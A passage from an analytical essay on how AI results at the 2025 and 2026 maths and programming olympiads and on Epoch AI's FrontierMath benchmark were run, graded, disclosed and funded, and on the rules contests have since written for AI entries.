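- suggest promising approaches, and step in when a student spends too long on a bad one;
- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best;
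- withdraw the team without telling anyone if none of the solutions is satisfactory.

The students still write the solutions in every version, but Tao thought that a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these versions. He concluded that nobody should make simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and students, unless someone other than the competitors has controlled the test conditions.

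Most of his changes match something at least one company did. The table gives the companies' own descriptions, except for Harmonic's time, which comes from Emily Riehl's article in Scientific American.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Three days | Days |
| Questions | Official wording | Official wording | Experts translated them into formal statements | Staff translated them into formal statements |
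| Tools | None, and no internet | Not mentioned | Lean and a geometry program | Lean, a geometry program, and programming tools for finding candidate answers |
| Parallel work | Extra computing power during the test; no number of attempts given | Several solutions explored and combined at once; no number given | Thousands of conjectures for the harder problems, with the proved ones pooled | Many copies of the system, retrained on their own attempts |
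| Help with the content | None reported | General tips on Olympiad problems and a collection of worked solutions | Candidate answers from another model | Candidate answers from a language model |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models worked in ordinary language, kept closest to the students' rules but left out details about computing power. OpenAI's Wei credited his team's result partly to "test-time compute scaling", which means letting the model do more computation while it works on a problem. His colleague Noam Brown said that the model thinks for hours. Neither said how many attempts ran in parallel or how the system chose among them. Google DeepMind's "parallel thinking" resembles Tao's example of six students sharing their progress, but nobody outside the company knows how many attempts ran in parallel.

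Google DeepMind disclosed more than OpenAI did about the help its model received, which may have made its result look less pure. Its engineers added "general hints and tips" on Olympiad problems to the model's instructions and gave it access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It is unclear from the announcement whether the model could consult that collection during the exam, which would be like bringing in a textbook, or only trained on it, as a contestant would when preparing. Brown said that OpenAI's model used no tools and looked up no documents during the test, although the team had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data beforehand. As far as readers at the time could find, neither company released its prompts with the proofs, so nobody could check how general Google DeepMind's hints were.

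The candidate answers in the last row of the table are needed because a theorem in Lean must include the answer before the search for a proof can start. Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant that satisfies a certain condition. A student has to find the answer, 4, and then prove it, but the Lean theorem must already contain the 4. At both ByteDance and Harmonic, a language model proposed candidates first, which is fair if the language model counts as part of the system. If a person who knew the answer had picked the right candidate from a list, that would be a substantial hint. Neither team's account of its Olympiad run makes clear how the final candidate was chosen.

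The formal systems also used very large amounts of computing power. In its most compute-intensive setting, ByteDance's system generates about 5,000 conjectures about a problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses the few hundred most promising in its final attempt. Problems 3 and 4 required this setting. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Whenever a round of attempts failed, the company retrained the model on the record of those attempts and ran it on the same problem again, so the model was in effect trained on the problem it was being tested on.

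Tao's critics mostly accepted his facts but disputed how much they mattered. Some commentators replied that nearly any high-school student would still almost always score zero with these advantages. They excluded proof assistants, internet searches and hints clear enough to earn the first point on a question. They also saw no reason to forbid running many attempts at once in a test, since AI systems can do this in ordinary use. On this view, test conditions matter for ranking OpenAI against Google DeepMind, or either of them against a student, but much less for deciding whether AI has become far better at mathematics.

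I would put more weight on the purpose of the claim.

A policymaker who wants to know whether machines can now write Olympiad proofs can accept the reply, because the proofs exist and are correct. Estimating what the ability costs, or how soon it will reach ordinary users, requires the numbers in the "parallel work" row, which are missing for both of the best-known results. The reply also depends on the assumption that nobody gave the models decisive hints. This is probably true, but the only evidence is the companies' own statements.

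### What outsiders could check

OpenAI posted its proofs on the day it announced its result, Google DeepMind published a document with its own, and Harmonic and ByteDance put their proof files online. Within days, readers with contest experience went through several of the ordinary-language proofs and expected them to get full marks. Nobody outside the companies could run the two experimental models, so the nearest available test was of public models.

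MathArena, the independent project of Balunovic and colleagues, ran that test on the same six problems. Its graders tried to stay close to how the contest awards partial credit. GPT-5 had the best average, 16 points, which was three short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, and the other four models averaged 7 or less. Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any argument, and Gemini sometimes cited theorems that do not exist when it could not find a proof.

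People who cited these results sometimes described them differently. Riehl wrote that the five public models in MathArena's first round had failed to produce a single completely correct solution, but Epoch AI reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in its best attempt. Chen wrote that one of the models had solved problem 3 consistently, which overstates the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.0 out of 7 on that problem over four attempts, or 20 points in total. Three perfect attempts would have earned at least 21 points, so it had at most two.

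MathArena tested different models from the ones the companies used, so its scores neither confirm nor refute the companies' claims. They do show how much better the announced results were than what a customer could get at the time by asking a model for a proof. Huang and Yang then narrowed that gap by having Gemini 2.5 Pro check and repair its own drafts, which got it to solve five of the six problems. In an early version, they had added hints to two of the problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. Their later pipeline works with three different models. The result makes the companies' claims more believable, because if a commercial model could solve five problems with better software around it, a stronger experimental model would not have needed secret human help to score 35.

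Results on the 2025 problems became harder to interpret as time passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the contest, as Huang and Yang point out, but GPT-5 came out afterwards, so its release date does not rule out contamination. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed a gold-level score on the same problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), when the questions and many solutions had been online for four months. A month later, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a new version of the company's system proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours, compared with about a week for the July version. The Lean proofs are still correct, but a problem no longer tests how a system handles something new once its developer has spent months with that problem and already solved it.

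### Five accessible problems and one very hard one

Epoch AI thinks the score would show little even if every company's account were accurate and every mark were right, because of which problems happened to be chosen. The table shows Chen's difficulty ratings alongside the best average score by any public model in MathArena's test and the marks that three of the companies reported.

| Problem | Difficulty rating | Best public model's average (out of 7) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | ByteDance at the deadline |
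|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 (GPT-5) | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.3 (Grok 4) | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 (GPT-5) | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 (GPT-5) | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

An Olympiad normally has two easy problems, two of medium difficulty and two hard ones. In 2025, five problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or below, and the other was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. Chen noticed the shortage of hard problems before the students did. He woke at five in the morning to try problem 3, which is usually one of the two hardest, and had a full solution by six. He knew then that the medal boundaries would be high. Almost everyone ranked from 9th to 90th had essentially solved the same five problems.

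Because of that gap, systems of very different ability can get the same score. A system that solves every problem rated up to 25 and nothing harder would score 35 on the 2025 paper, and so would a much stronger one that solves everything rated up to 45. On a paper with four problems rated 25 or below and two rated 35 and 40, the weaker system would score 28 and the stronger one a perfect 42. So the 2025 result placed OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models within a very wide range of ability, and it could not show which was better.

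Problem 6 was too hard to be informative. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The answer is much smaller than the obvious guess of 4,048, and Epoch AI concluded that no language model had found it, let alone proved it. OpenAI's model did not submit a solution. Wei said that it "knew" it did not have a correct one. That ability would be useful in a system whose wrong proofs read so well, but only OpenAI could observe it, as with the time limit.

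One weakness in Epoch AI's argument is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. *Seed-Prover* warns that they may not match how hard a problem is for a language model working in Lean. Problem 1, for example, was the easiest of the six for students, but it was the one that ByteDance's system could not finish in time, and no public model in MathArena's first round solved it. Epoch AI itself noticed that the experimental models used paragraphs of algebra to reach a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence, apparently because they cannot visualize what happens when a line is removed from the side of a triangle. Solving problem 1 was therefore more of an advance than its rating of 5 suggests. Epoch AI guesses that the models simply needed more thinking time to work around the difficulty.

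The argument is stronger against comparisons with the previous year. Luong and Lockhart called their result "a significant advance" on 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28. *IMO 2025* cautions that the exam changes so much from year to year that an exact comparison is essentially impossible, and the seven-point rise is a poor guide to what had improved. One of the 2024 systems, AlphaProof, had solved a problem rated 40, harder than any that a company's system solved in 2025. The test conditions did change. In 2024 experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the computation took two to three days, whereas in 2025 Gemini worked from the official wording within the students' time limit. Most of the progress is in these conditions, which Dolinar said the IMO could not validate.

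## Contests that wrote rules for AI entries

In 2025 the IMO had no published rules for AI companies, which led to most of that summer's disputes. Organisers of several contests have since set conditions for AI entries. Some mark only the answers, while others also try to check how a system produced them.

### Shanghai, July 2026

At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students scored a perfect 42. Two Chinese companies said their AI systems had done the same, AFP reported. Huawei's system was named after its assistant, Celia, and the model from Xiaohongshu, a social network known in English as RedNote, was called dots-note-3.0. The gold boundary was 29 points, according to 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), a Chinese article about Xiaohongshu's model. Either entry could therefore have lost 13 points to a strict grader and still reached gold, whereas in 2025 losing a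 single point would have been enough to miss it.

The companies received each day's problems only after students had finished that day's exam and had to return their proofs as PDF files by a deadline. This account comes from 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), a Chinese news story on Xiaohongshu's result. The model read the problems in English, staff could only keep the system running, and IMO graders from several countries marked the answers by the official standard. Xiaohongshu told AFP that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited".

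Neither report gives the length of the deadline. The length matters because people start posting solutions online soon after a contest ends, and a system with internet access might find them.

The IMO does not appear to have published its conditions for companies, a list of those that entered, or the scores of any that did badly. IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) date from 16 July 2025, the second exam day of that year's Olympiad, and contain no clause on AI. The annual regulations for the Shanghai Olympiad, which the IMO last updated in December 2025, do not contain one either. Public information about the conditions comes from the companies and the reporters who covered them.

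For students, the regulations require a chief invigilator to report to the jury on how the exams were conducted, and the jury must approve the report. The companies' accounts mention no invigilator. An explicit ban on human help is an improvement on 2025, but a company that broke the ban on its own premises would probably not be caught.

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Huawei's score. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a notice that reads like company publicity, says the IMO had specially invited Huawei and quotes him as saying, "The solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". A year earlier, in the announcement by Google DeepMind (2025), he said that the company "has reached the much-desired milestone". The newer wording is more careful because it attributes the score to the solutions, which are what the graders saw.

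The organisers of the International Physics Olympiad were less careful later that month. Huawei's system scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory exam. 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026) quotes the contest's secretariat calling this a "gold-medal performance" and "a historic milestone", although students' medals also depend on an experimental exam worth another 20 points.

#### What sat the exam

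Students at the IMO may use only writing and drawing instruments, but both companies' systems used software. Xiaohongshu's model wrote several candidate proofs, looked for gaps in them, and then repaired and combined them, repeating the cycle as needed. It could run Python code but did not use Lean, according to 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026). Huawei's system was built for contests, and its tools included symbolic algebra and geometric drawing. 钟 (2026) notes in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that it was not a general-purpose model. These reports do not include the number of drafts or the amount of computing power used, which were also missing for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025.

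Xiaohongshu published its proofs, so outsiders can check them. Problem 3 is a game in which one player cuts up pieces of wood and the other tries to limit the length lost. A medallist from China's national olympiad told reporters that students usually turn it into a question about connected graphs. The model instead chose pieces that shrink by a fixed factor and proved by induction that the loss stays under one bound wherever the opponent cuts.

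The company also promised to release the model. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported on 22 July that dots-note-3.0 was still in beta and would be released "in the near future". On 14 August the company released dots3-note preview, which 字母榜 describes as a model from the same series as the one that took the exam. Outsiders can run this model, which they could not do with either experimental model in 2025. But a rerun would test a related model, not the one that took the exam, on problems that had been public for a month.

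Both companies claimed to be first, and there was no official table of AI entrants to settle the matter. Xiaohongshu said its model was the first *large language model* to achieve a perfect score under official judging, while Huawei's publicity called its system the first *agent* to do so. NetEase added to the confusion on the morning of 22 July by calling Xiaohongshu's model the second in the world to reach an officially recognised gold standard, after Google's Gemini, although Huawei's notice had appeared the previous evening.

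The announcements also came early. Many coordinators in 2025 had wanted companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony. The 2026 Olympiad ended on Monday 20 July, and Huawei's result was public by Tuesday night, so any waiting period the IMO set that year was very short.

### Perfect scores from unofficial tests

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran his own unofficial test of four AI systems on the 2026 problems. He used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a system from the start-up Axiom Math. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. Das wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42, and concluded that AI "has officially moved well past IMO math". AFP's report does not name a grader or give a time limit or number of attempts.

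Axiom's result is easier to check because its system writes proofs in Lean. As with Harmonic's proofs in 2025, a person still has to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems.

Anthropic reported a perfect score in the system card describing Claude Opus 5's abilities and risks. The model produced 24 solutions, or four per problem if evenly divided. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance.

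Choosing the solutions in advance prevents a company from reporting only the best attempts. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of a correct proof on each try at each of the six problems, and the tries are independent. Its chance of a perfect score is then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

with one specified solution per problem, and

$$(1-0.2^4)^6 \approx 0.99$$

if the tester keeps the best of four. Perfect scores on specified solutions are therefore much stronger evidence of reliability than best-of-n scores such as Cline's.

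The panel's verdict is harder to interpret. If each of three graders passes a flawed proof 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will pass it one time in a thousand. But if they all make the same mistakes, the panel will pass it one time in ten, as often as a single grader would. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because language models are trained on similar material and may accept the same bad arguments. The panel may be especially likely to miss an error that the model that wrote the proof also missed.

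Human experts provided only a small check on the panel, because they graded 6 of the 24 solutions. If the panel had wrongly accepted only one solution, there was a 75% chance that the experts didn't grade it. If it had wrongly accepted two, on different problems, the experts would have missed both about 56% of the time. The human grades therefore support the score of 42, but the claim that all 24 solutions were right depends mostly on the panel. The whole result is self-reported because Anthropic ran the test itself, although the test's design deals with selection better than any company's announcement did in 2025.

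Cline was the most open about failures. Its list for the 2026 problems includes 21 points for GLM 5.2 and 16, the same as the median student, for a small version of Qwen. The problems could still separate weaker models, but they could not rank the strongest ones, because a perfect score sets only a minimum for a system's ability.

### Programming contests and automatic judges

In a programming contest, the contest's server runs each submitted program on hidden test inputs within set limits on time and memory. Nobody has to read the code or decide how leniently to treat a missing step. If OpenAI submits to that server, the question of who graded its work, which was raised about its proofs in 2025, is unlikely to arise.

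Automatic judging has weaknesses of its own. A wrong program can pass if the tests happen to miss its error. Contestants also learn the verdict during the contest and can try again, so the judge becomes part of the search for an answer. Take a system with only a 10% chance of success on each independent submission. With 50 submissions, the limit for each problem at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), its chance of solving the problem is

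$$1-0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

Students have the same limit, so this doesn't break the rules. But a machine can write 50 different programs in the time a student needs to write one or two. At the Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, a contestant hands in one proof and learns the mark days later.

#### The Informatics Olympiad, Bolivia

The IOI, a contest for secondary-school students, began in Sucre days after the 2025 IMO ended. The committee minutes published by IOI (2025) show the organisers writing rules for AI companies during the event. The president, Sun Teck Tan, told the committee that some companies had been invited after its March meeting. The idea had come up in sponsorship talks, and most of the committee had not been involved. One company was competing on site, and two were competing remotely, starting an hour after the students. Nobody had signed an agreement, and only the on-site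 company had a protocol to follow.

Committee member Benjamin Burton described the backlash at the IMO, where he said people had objected to the secrecy and short notice and wanted the emphasis to stay on the students. He asked the organisers to tell all volunteers about the AI entries, so that anyone with a personal objection could step aside. Within days the committee had a set of conditions:

- Staff would check on-site entries, including that they had no internet access. These companies could say that IOI staff had verified the absence of meaningful human interaction.
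- Online entries would be "verified only by the honour system", and the companies had to say so when they published.
- Every company had to wait until a week after the start of the closing ceremony, and the IOI had to approve the text.
- No company could mention another AI company in its results.
- All of them should report any human interaction in as much detail as possible, to help the IOI design later rules.

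These conditions address the main complaints from the IMO almost one by one. The requirement for online entrants is especially good because readers learn from the announcement itself what nobody checked.

The minutes name none of the companies. OpenAI announced on 11 August, two days after the waiting period ended, that it had entered the online category and scored higher than all but five of the 330 students. The best-known AI result from Sucre therefore came from the unsupervised category. The automatic judge could confirm that the programs worked, but there is only OpenAI's word that no human helped.

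National delegations complained that they had not known about the AI entries. The committee planned to apologize and decided to tell them that the companies were paying. The treasurer, Eljakim Schrijvers, said the sums were substantial but that the exact amounts were part of private sponsorship agreements.

The delegates voted 32 to 1 in a straw poll for holding an AI competition, with a strong push to make it on-site only. The scientific committee also recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results in future, to leave "no room for cheating". The delegates seem to have objected much more to the secrecy than to AI taking part.

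#### The university finals, Baku

A month later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI attempted the problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university students. In Baku, 139 teams had five hours for 12 problems, and only the top four teams won gold. Lin and Cheng describe Google's entry as a live run in a remote online environment, under the organisers' guidance. Gemini started ten minutes after the students and solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. One of the ten, which no university team solved, was about filling a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts as quickly as possible.

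The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected submission on a problem the team eventually solves. Google's total was 677 minutes, which would have put it second. The comparison is inexact because a university team has three members who share one computer, while Google ran multiple copies of Gemini that each proposed solutions, tested them and built on one another's attempts.

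OpenAI said that its models solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The ninth submission counts as a success under the contest's rules, but at the Mathematical Olympiad only the first answer would have counted.

The ICPC's confirmation of Google's result had the same limits as the IMO's in July. Lin and Cheng note that the organisers confirmed the solutions as complete and accepted, but that this review did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. Google was therefore not claiming that the organisers had validated the run itself, although the phrase "under the guidance of the competition organizers" might suggest that somebody had watched it.

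### The AI Models Track at the AI Olympiad

The most detailed published rules come from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), where secondary-school students build machine-learning programs. For its August 2026 contest in Astana, IOAI added an AI Models Track with a separate ranking. It scheduled two six-hour sessions with three problems each and released the problems to companies at the start of the matching student round.

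Under the rules in the Q&A on IOAI's *AI Model Track* page, each company runs its system on its own hardware. The system writes code and submits it to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which runs every entry's code on the same type of machine. A system may submit up to 50 times per problem. The organisers supply the starting prompt and a second prompt for restarting a system that has stopped on its own. Staff may watch the output and restart a failed service, but may not correct or debug anything.

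#### What the jury checks

A company that wants a medal has to give the jury confidential records of both sessions. These must include the model's timestamped inputs and outputs, every use of a tool, the work of any subordinate agents, and all prompts written by people. No contest organiser in 2025 is known to have asked for records this thorough. Unless the company falsified them, the records would show any hint from an engineer or a large number of discarded drafts. In the earlier contests, a company could leave either out of its announcement.

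The records still come from the company, which is presumably why IOAI gives awards only to open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) and others that the public can use. The jury can try to reproduce those models' results. A private model receives a rank for reference but cannot win a medal. Under this rule, neither of the experimental models that scored 35 at the 2025 IMO would have been eligible for one.

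The jury may not be able to rerun an entry even if the model is public, because IOAI counts the surrounding software as part of the AI system, and a company may keep that software private. Even with the model and the software, the jury could get a different score by chance, and the rules do not specify how close the two scores must be.

Each company may also nominate one representative, subject to approval, to the track's jury, which checks the companies. Jury members can ask questions and propose decisions, but the scientific committee and the board make the binding ones. Only jury members assigned to verification see the confidential records, but the rules do not expressly exclude company representatives from that work.

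#### What the public sees

IOAI does not let a company withdraw after competing, but within 48 hours of seeing its scores, the company must choose whether to appear on the leaderboard under its own name or a pseudonym. Readers can therefore see that an entry did badly without learning whose it was. This would at least let them count the failures, whereas other milestone claims are distorted by the many that go unreported.

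The published score is a percentile that shows a system's position among the AI entries, not how well it did on the problems. IOAI adjusts each score relative to the best AI score on that task, so a system could come first in a weak field with 40% of the available marks or finish in the lower half of a strong one with 80%. An AI "gold" from this track is not comparable with a student's gold, and IOAI reserves for itself the right to compare AI results with people's.

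Some of the other disclosures IOAI asks for are better than usual. Companies must declare which tools they used, and IOAI expects them to publish time, cost and the amount of text processed. Each system must also write a short report on every problem, and IOAI publishes these reports. The problems become public within six weeks, so outsiders can run their own tests.

IOAI states that a place in the ranking "shall not constitute certification, endorsement or approval of any AI model", but it also promises "official verified rankings". If the jury confirms that a named system produced its answers without human help, it has certified that part of the claim, despite the disclaimer. The disclaimer makes more sense as a warning against treating a contest result as proof that a product suits some other use.

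#### What entrants pay

An organisation may enter up to three systems, at most one of them private. The first is free and each additional one costs €25,000, but sponsors get their first two free. Representatives who attend in person pay €1,700 each, although the fee for an additional system covers two of them.

A company with more than 500 employees can enter more than three systems, because each unit headed by a vice-president or equivalent counts as a separate organisation. IOAI gives the departments of Google DeepMind as an example. A company with five such units could enter 15 systems for €250,000 and put its name only to the units that did well, which is best-of-n selection at the level of a company. The fee would hardly deter a large AI developer.

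The organisers also changed some terms later. The rules gave 15 July as the registration deadline, but the later questions and answers gave 27 July, eight days before the first session. IOAI had warned of possible updates on its *Rules & Format* page but said they would not substantially change the format.

### Which faults remain

| Fault at the 2025 IMO | IMO 2026 | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | AI Models Track 2026 |
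|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company could choose its own graders | Organisers graded the entries | Automatic judge | Automatic judge | Automatic scoring, then a jury |
| Nobody outside watched the run | Human help banned, but no known supervision | Staff checked on-site entries only | Organisers guided Google's run but did not validate the process | Jury reads the company's records and may rerun public models |
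| Results came out during the celebrations | First announcement a day after the event | One-week delay | Google waited 13 days | No stated ban on announcing one's own percentile |
| Companies could hide poor results | No known list of entrants or scores | No stated duty to publish | No known duty to publish | No withdrawal, but pseudonyms allowed |
| No published rules | None found in the regulations | Written during the event | Google says it followed the contest's rules | Published beforehand |

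Independent grading has been the easiest safeguard to add, since contests already have graders or automatic judges. Supervision is harder because a large AI system runs in a data centre, and an official standing next to a laptop in Sucre may see only the screen. Competing on site still makes secret help harder to get if the staff control the network connection. But a system that runs in a remote data centre needs a connection to compete, so an on-site-only rule may exclude the most capable systems or force the organisers to allow a link they cannot fully inspect.

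Publishing every entrant's score would take little effort by comparison, but companies may stay away if a poor result would become public, as the talk before the 2025 IMO suggested. Pseudonyms are a reasonable compromise for a contest that wants to attract entrants and study AI systems in general, but they hide how many other entries a company made, which readers need to know to judge that company's claim. IOAI could keep the pseudonyms and still publish, with each named result, the number of entries that company made.

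Taking money from entrants makes organisers less likely to insist on their rules. The IOI accepted substantial sums from companies whose announcements it also had to approve, and kept the amounts private. IOAI publishes its entry fees, but sponsors receive a discount and every entrant can seek a seat on the jury. There is no evidence that any organiser changed a score for a sponsor, and automatic judging would make that difficult. Sponsors are more likely to influence whether organisers admit unsupervised entries, how much they publish and how warmly they congratulate the winner.

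## FrontierMath and OpenAI's o3: a test paid for by the company it measured

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. OpenAI paid for the problems and owned them. It announced a record score about a month before the public learned that it also had most of the answers. Contest organisers have taken money from companies whose systems they were grading, but OpenAI's role in FrontierMath went well beyond sponsorship.

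According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, added later, is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

Every problem has an answer that a program can check, often a whole number. The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and nobody grades the reasoning behind it. This avoids the Olympiad's problem of some graders being stricter than others, but a model can earn the point without a proof. The problem writers try to make answers hard to guess, but models can still take shortcuts. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone notes that models solved two of his problems validly, but with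 numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

### The announcement and the undisclosed sponsor

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in the livestream that every system then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath. BusinessGhana quotes him as adding that "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". Fortune (2025) put the score at "a shade over 25%".

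That same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper included thanks to OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. The public dispute began in January 2025, when one of Epoch AI's contractors posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email problems or write them in shared online editors, in case the problems leaked. The contractor believed that most of them expected only Epoch AI to hold the problems and run the test.

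Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the same thread. He wrote that Epoch AI's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Other forum members told him to get the agreement in writing.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. Epoch AI was free to test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else, including OpenAI's rivals.

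Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So the contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI to the mathematicians, but not why it told many of them nothing about the sponsor. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI had told some of them about funding from an AI laboratory without naming it. Jaime Sevilla, the director, gave a slightly different account in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), writing that contributors who explicitly asked had learned of OpenAI's funding.

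#### A holdout set that did not exist yet

Besiroglu's apology said an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set of problems allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that his team was still developing that set and had not verified the 25% score. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

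A few days later, Epoch AI clarified that OpenAI would also receive the statements of the 50 new problems, and only the solutions would stay secret. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this broke Glazer's promise, and as the promise was worded, he was right. A company that has the statements can pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or train its model on similar ones.

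The verbal agreement also had a gap because it covered only training. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a company could run dozens of experimental models on the problems and keep whichever design scored best. Its developers would then have tuned the final model to the test without training it on any of the questions. OpenAI answered that it had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide the development of o3, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. The company did have little time to do either, since Epoch AI had announced the test only in November 2024.

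### Why the released model scored 10%

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, according to Candid.Technology. Two days later, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI published its own result, in which the released model solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. At least four differences, none involving dishonesty, could have contributed to the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's.

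OpenAI attributed the difference to changes in the model. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that the company said the released o3 was "tuned for speed". This is plausible for a product that has to answer customers quickly and cheaply. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's December runs, so it could not measure how much the tuning had lowered the score.

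More computing power is the best-supported explanation, because Mark Chen had said in December that the settings were aggressive. Epoch AI's test may also have set a tight limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. The limit is now a million tokens per problem, so in April it was presumably about 100,000, and a model still working when it reached the limit would have lost the point.

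Epoch AI suggested two further reasons. OpenAI may have used "a more powerful internal scaffold", meaning a better test setup, though that setup is not public. The two organisations also used different sets of problems. OpenAI may have run an early set of 180, while Epoch AI ran 290.

The sizes of the two sets put a limit on how much the choice of problems can explain. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 solved problems. Suppose the larger set contained all of the earlier 180, except for the ten problems that Epoch AI had since made public. In the case most favourable to OpenAI, all 29 solved problems were among the original 180, and the model would have solved all ten public ones as well. Its score on the original set would then have been

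$$\frac{29+10}{180} \approx 0.22$$

or 22%. Even then, it would have fallen short of 25%, so under these assumptions at least one other difference must have mattered.

Neither organisation has shown how much each factor contributed. Running the December model under Epoch AI's settings, or the released one under OpenAI's, would have largely answered that question. The low score is weak evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained on the answers, since a model that had memorised them would probably have scored above 10%, even after being tuned for speed.

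The stronger complaint is that OpenAI's livestream promoted the higher score, although, as BusinessGhana notes, the December results also included a lower-bound score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, as of September 2025, no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's tests, but GPT-5 came close at 24.83%. Nine months after the announcement, an outside tester using its standard settings still could not get the advertised score from any model.

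### Ownership and money after the dispute

In June 2025 Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch AI would own its future tests, offer companies equal access and tell contributors who was paying.

Tier 4 was already under way, so it stayed under the old arrangement, which Epoch AI improved by withholding some problems entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and none of the other 20. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all 290 problem statements and 237 of the solutions.

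The newer parts of FrontierMath follow Sevilla's promise more closely. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, consists of unsolved problems, so a company cannot obtain the answers in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI alone owns Open Problems and that anyone may buy the programs that check solutions. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers can check unlimited attempts, which helps with research but makes solutions found this way hard to compare with those from Epoch AI's standard four runs per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds 68 open problems, with proofs checked in Lean and a fixed budget for every system.

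Epoch AI still takes money from the companies it tests. Its *Funders* list includes payments from Google DeepMind and xAI for model evaluations, and from OpenAI for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. It gives amounts for most donations, the largest being $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for work that companies commissioned. Readers therefore can't tell how much money Epoch AI would lose by offending one of these companies.

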